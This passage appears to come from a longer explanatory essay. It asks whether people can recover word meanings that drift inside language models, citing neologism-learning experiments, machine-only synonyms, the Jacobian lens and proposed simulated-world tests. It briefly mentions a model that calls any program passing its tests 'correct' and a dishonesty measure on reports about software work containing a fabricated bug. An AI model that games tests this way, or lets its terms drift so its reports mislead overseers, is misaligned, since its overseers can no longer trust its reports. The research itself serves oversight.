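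Two learners can also agree on every case so far and still have different concepts. Ramidi and Scharp use the philosopher Nelson Goodman's example of "grue", which in their version applies to green things observed before 2050 and to blue things not observed by then. Until 2050, a speaker who used "grue" this way would apply it to the same observed emeralds as a speaker who used it to mean green. The model that came to write "correct" for any program that passes its tests is a more practical case, since its concept differs from ours only for faulty programs that pass.

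### Asking a model what a word means

It may be simpler to ask the model. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose a way to do this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They argue that human vocabulary isn't adequate for the concepts models learn, and that people should add new words, or *neologisms*, to talk to models about them.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. They added a new word to its vocabulary as a single token, then trained it on requests such as "Give me a ~concept answer" paired with answers that showed the concept, such as single-sentence answers. Training changed only the new word's vector, so the model behaves exactly as before unless somebody uses the word.

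The researchers then asked the model what the word meant. The model had never been given a definition, but it described a word trained on deliberately wrong answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

A model can easily make up an explanation, so the researchers checked each one with a *plug-in evaluation*. They replaced the new word in the request with the explanation and measured how much of the effect remained, where 0% is the model's normal behaviour and 100% is behaviour like the training examples. The long explanations combined the model's answers to twelve questions, summarised by a stronger model.

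| Concept | New word | Long explanation | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The explanations usually worked well, but a high score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is accurate. The explanation for wrong answers told the model to give random words, strings of characters and misspellings. These instructions made the model's answers even more wrong than the training examples, but a reader would not guess from them that the word meant "incorrect".

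In an early experiment with a word for single-sentence answers, the model produced "lack" as a synonym. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms* because they have similar effects on models but seem unrelated to a human reader.

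The word "lack" would do fairly well in a plug-in evaluation but would still mislead any English speaker. The evaluation checks whether an explanation has the intended effect on the model, so it needs a second check in which people read the explanation and predict what the model will do.

The method can create words for concepts that have no ordinary name. One word stood for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Requests with this word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for requests that gave five examples instead.

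Recovering a drifted meaning is a different task from this one, in which the researchers chose the concept, supplied the examples and created the word, and the model could read the word but not write it. With "scoreboard", the model has changed the meaning of a word that people already know, and when asked what it means, the model might give the dictionary definition. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt says that nobody has yet worked out the conditions under which models can describe what they have learned.

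### Words a model is ready to say

Researchers can also look inside a model for what it could say if asked. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe a tool for this called the *Jacobian lens*. They take the activations h at a middle layer ℓ and position t, and calculate how a small change there would affect the final layer at that position and every later one. They average this over a thousand texts:

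J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], for t′ ≥ t.

Combining this with the model's last step, which turns final activations into scores for words, gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Averaging keeps a pattern's general tendency to make the model say a word and removes effects particular to one text. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange", although the model never wrote the word.

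Gurnee and colleagues tested whether these directions affect what the model reports by asking it to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. When they replaced the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" before it answered, it said "Rugby". They then split the model's full pattern for each concept into a part made up of a few word directions and a remainder. Although the first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance, swapping it brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The 5% fell to zero when they prevented the concept from re-entering the word directions in later layers.

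So a model can report a concept only through a small part of its activity, but the rest still affects its output. A model can evidently use a distinction without having it ready to put into words. When the model had to predict the next word of a story set in the past, it chose the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when the model was asked when the events took place.

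A more basic limitation in recovering meaning is that the lens labels each direction with the model's own words. If "scoreboard" has come to mean "grader", the lens will probably show "scoreboard", so a reader won't learn that the meaning has changed. But researchers could check whether "grader" appears alongside it, and whether swapping the two directions leaves the model's answer unchanged. These checks would provide evidence about the word's meaning without relying on the model's own explanation. The lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, although there are extensions for longer phrases.

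One further experiment suggests that what a model would say is connected to what it does. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to explain its ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions, on reports about software work that included a fabricated bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. Developers might similarly train a model to explain its terms when interrupted, to try to keep its use of them ordinary. The experiment doesn't show that this would work, because it measured honesty, not word meanings.

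Researchers could settle whether people can recover changed meanings only with a model whose new concepts they already knew. Ramidi and Scharp suggest simulated worlds where the researchers control the facts. In such a world, a language model could learn by reward to sort crates into useful categories that have no English names, such as crates that are safe to stack only if they arrived wet. Once the model began using a word for one of these categories, a translator without access to the hidden facts would try to explain the word in English. People would then use the explanation to predict how the model would label new crates, including some where the word's ordinary meaning would give the wrong answer.

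If people predicted the labels about as well as a second model trained on the same task, they could recover the meaning in practice. If the translator succeeded with categories that human text already describes but failed with new ones, convergence would help little with the words that most need translating.
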